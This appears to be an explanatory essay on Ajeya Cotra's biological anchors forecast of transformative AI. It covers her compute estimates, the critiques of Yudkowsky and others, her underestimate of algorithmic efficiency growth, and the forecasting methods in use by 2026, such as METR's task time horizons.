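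The horizon is roughly the amount of data it takes to find out whether a change to the model helped. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but the effect of a business decision might not be clear for months. Suppose a model needs ten trillion data points, each lasting 1,000 subjective seconds, and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second. Training then takes 10¹³ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ FLOP. If each data point lasted one second, training would take 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

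The genome anchor allows only about 780 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A system this small that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would have to use each parameter more than a million times a second. It would therefore be closer to a short program with a long running time than to a large circuit. Training it takes a lot of compute because the anchor treats each parameter setting like an animal's genome, which may take years of life to test.

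To estimate the computation done over evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Over 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds, a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 6,000 FLOP per second for each animal. This is plausible for a worm with 7,000 connections if each connection carries one signal a second and each signal takes one FLOP.

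Cotra projected three trends to turn these requirements into dates. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. These projections gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

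Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. She had assumed that a transformative model would need to do nearly everything a remote scientific worker does, but now thought that automating AI research might be enough. This was the main reason for the update, and it had little to do with brains. If people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that made their research ten times faster would reduce this to one year. She also thought that models trained on short tasks, such as writing code, could do much of this research, which made the anchors that required less computation more plausible.

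### The lifetime anchor and real training runs

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real AI systems. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in all.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of the simple lifetime estimate. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Epoch's later estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Grok 4's training therefore used about 500 times the simple lifetime estimate.

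PaLM was far below human level, so 10²⁴ FLOP of training was not enough to reach it with the methods of 2022. One explanation is that the brain performs more than 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP in a lifetime, and Grok 4's training compute exceeds the top of that range. But Dettmers' estimate of 10²¹ FLOP per second implies 10³⁰ FLOP in a lifetime, far more than any published estimate of a model's training compute.

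Another explanation is that childhood is only part of the brain's training. A baby starts with a nervous system shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model usually starts with random weights. Children also learn by exploring, asking questions and following a school curriculum, while language models learn from a vast quantity of text, much of it of poor quality. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that people learn from only a few billion tokens of language, at most about a hundredth of what language models use. However, a language model learns facts about thousands of subjects and dozens of languages, which no person does in 32 years, so some of the extra computation goes toward this broader knowledge.

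Training runs have therefore passed 10²⁴ FLOP without producing a human-like mind, which shows that this much compute isn't enough by itself. A different algorithm could still produce one with the same compute. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, every adult's brain has done so, starting from what evolution provided.

Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough either. Her median for this anchor was 10²⁸, partly because she judged that machine learning was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain. She arrived at this factor by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, a commenter named David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, although learning algorithms changed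 enormously over that time. The comparisons are therefore poor evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. He argued that knowing how much computation a brain performs does little to predict when a quite different algorithm will start to work. Someone in 1900 who had measured the power of a bird's muscles could not have reliably predicted when the first aeroplane would fly, because no one yet had a working design.

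According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky thought that Moravec was wrong to ignore training, and that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between a human childhood and all of evolution. But the simple estimates above put that range at 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take 17 years to cross even if computing budgets grew tenfold every year.

One reply is that the anchors describe only one route to AI, training a very large model with known methods. A new method might arrive sooner, so on this view the forecast is a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, makes a similar point on his blog Cold Takes, with two claims that don't depend on choosing the right anchor. He thought that AI models would reach a size comparable to the brain's within about a decade, and that even some of the very expensive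 anchors would probably become affordable this century.

The evolution anchor is a less secure upper limit than it seems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that it counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Evolution took place in an environment that already existed, but a programmer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate predators, food and weather, which might take more computation than simulating the animals.

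Developments since 2020 support Cotra on some points and Yudkowsky on another. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that progress came mostly from larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But Yudkowsky argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because either current methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones in the meantime. That now looks right, because current methods seem to be succeeding quickly.

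His logical point still holds. A smooth trend in computation doesn't show how much computation a system will need to do a scientist's work. Cotra's anchors are assumptions about that amount, and six years of smooth progress have tested them much less than they have tested her trends.

### The error in algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's largest known mistake was unrelated to the brain: it was to underestimate the growth of "effective compute", which is the amount of computation a training run uses, multiplied by how much more efficient its algorithms are than those of a reference year. Cotra expected the effective compute of the largest runs to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to an analysis that John Crox published in 2025 with data from Epoch. Actual computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and efficiency grew 3-fold.

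She had assumed that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year. At that rate, they become about five times as efficient over six years, compared with more than 700 times if their efficiency triples every year.

Cotra's main evidence for the rate of algorithmic progress was a single paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate in her forecast because she thought researchers would make less progress on a broad goal than on one well-defined benchmark. Later researchers found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her model.

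By a rough calculation, the mistake changes when training compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor by about nine years. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 10¹¹ times as much. At 3.6-fold growth a year, an increase of that size takes about 20 years, until 2040. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes less than 11, until 2031. The calculation assumes constant growth, but Cotra expected growth to slow in later decades.

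At the same growth rate, the largest training runs would have passed Cotra's lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2024, counting the compute that 2020's algorithms would have needed for the same results. Models at that time were useful but had not transformed the world, so the anchor seems too low even after her adjustments. She gave it a weight of only 5%.

Fast growth also makes the estimate of the brain's speed less important. For the simple lifetime anchor, going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range multiplies training computation by 10,000, which changes the date by about four years at 10.7-fold annual growth. The estimate matters more for the neural network anchors, because a larger network also needs more data. Cotra assumed that a network of N parameters needs data in proportion to N⁰·⁸, so total computation grows as N¹·⁸. A hundredfold increase in the estimate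 of the brain's speed then multiplies training computation by about 4,000. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in proportion to N, which raises that factor to 10,000.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's forecast would hardly change if it kept only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This can be read as support for her method, since several guesses averaged out to a plausible one, but it also means that the other anchors added little to the final date.

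### What forecasters use in 2026

In 2026, many forecasts of AI start from what systems can do. The research organisation METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It adds that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

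Forecasters turn this into a forecast by choosing a horizon that would matter and extrapolating to it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once its horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, a little over three doublings from 16 hours. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, so reaching a month would take a little over a year. This depends on the trend continuing beyond the range that METR can measure, and a month on METR's tasks may be easier than a month of real research.

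Cotra's horizon is how much data it takes during training to tell whether a change to the model helped, while METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can do. A model trained mostly on short pieces of text can learn to do tasks that take hours. METR's measurements therefore can't settle what horizon training requires, although Astral Codex Ten treats them as evidence about which of Cotra's horizons was right.

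Capability indices avoid relying on one kind of task. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and Epoch (September 2026) estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Forecasters can use the index to check whether progress is speeding up, but they have to choose the score at which a system could replace a researcher, because the index doesn't define one.

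Other models try to represent the feedback from AI to AI research. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include it, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. Davidson's model keeps more of Cotra's approach than the other methods here, because it still needs an estimate of the effective compute at which AI can do human work. Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons use people only as a standard of performance, so METR needs to know how long a programmer takes to fix a bug but doesn't need an estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

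Carlsmith's number may remain useful for longer in estimates of what happens after human-level AI exists. If running such a system takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could run up to about 100,000 such systems at human speed, provided that memory and data transfer were not limiting. If it takes 10²¹, the same data centre could run one at about a tenth of human speed.
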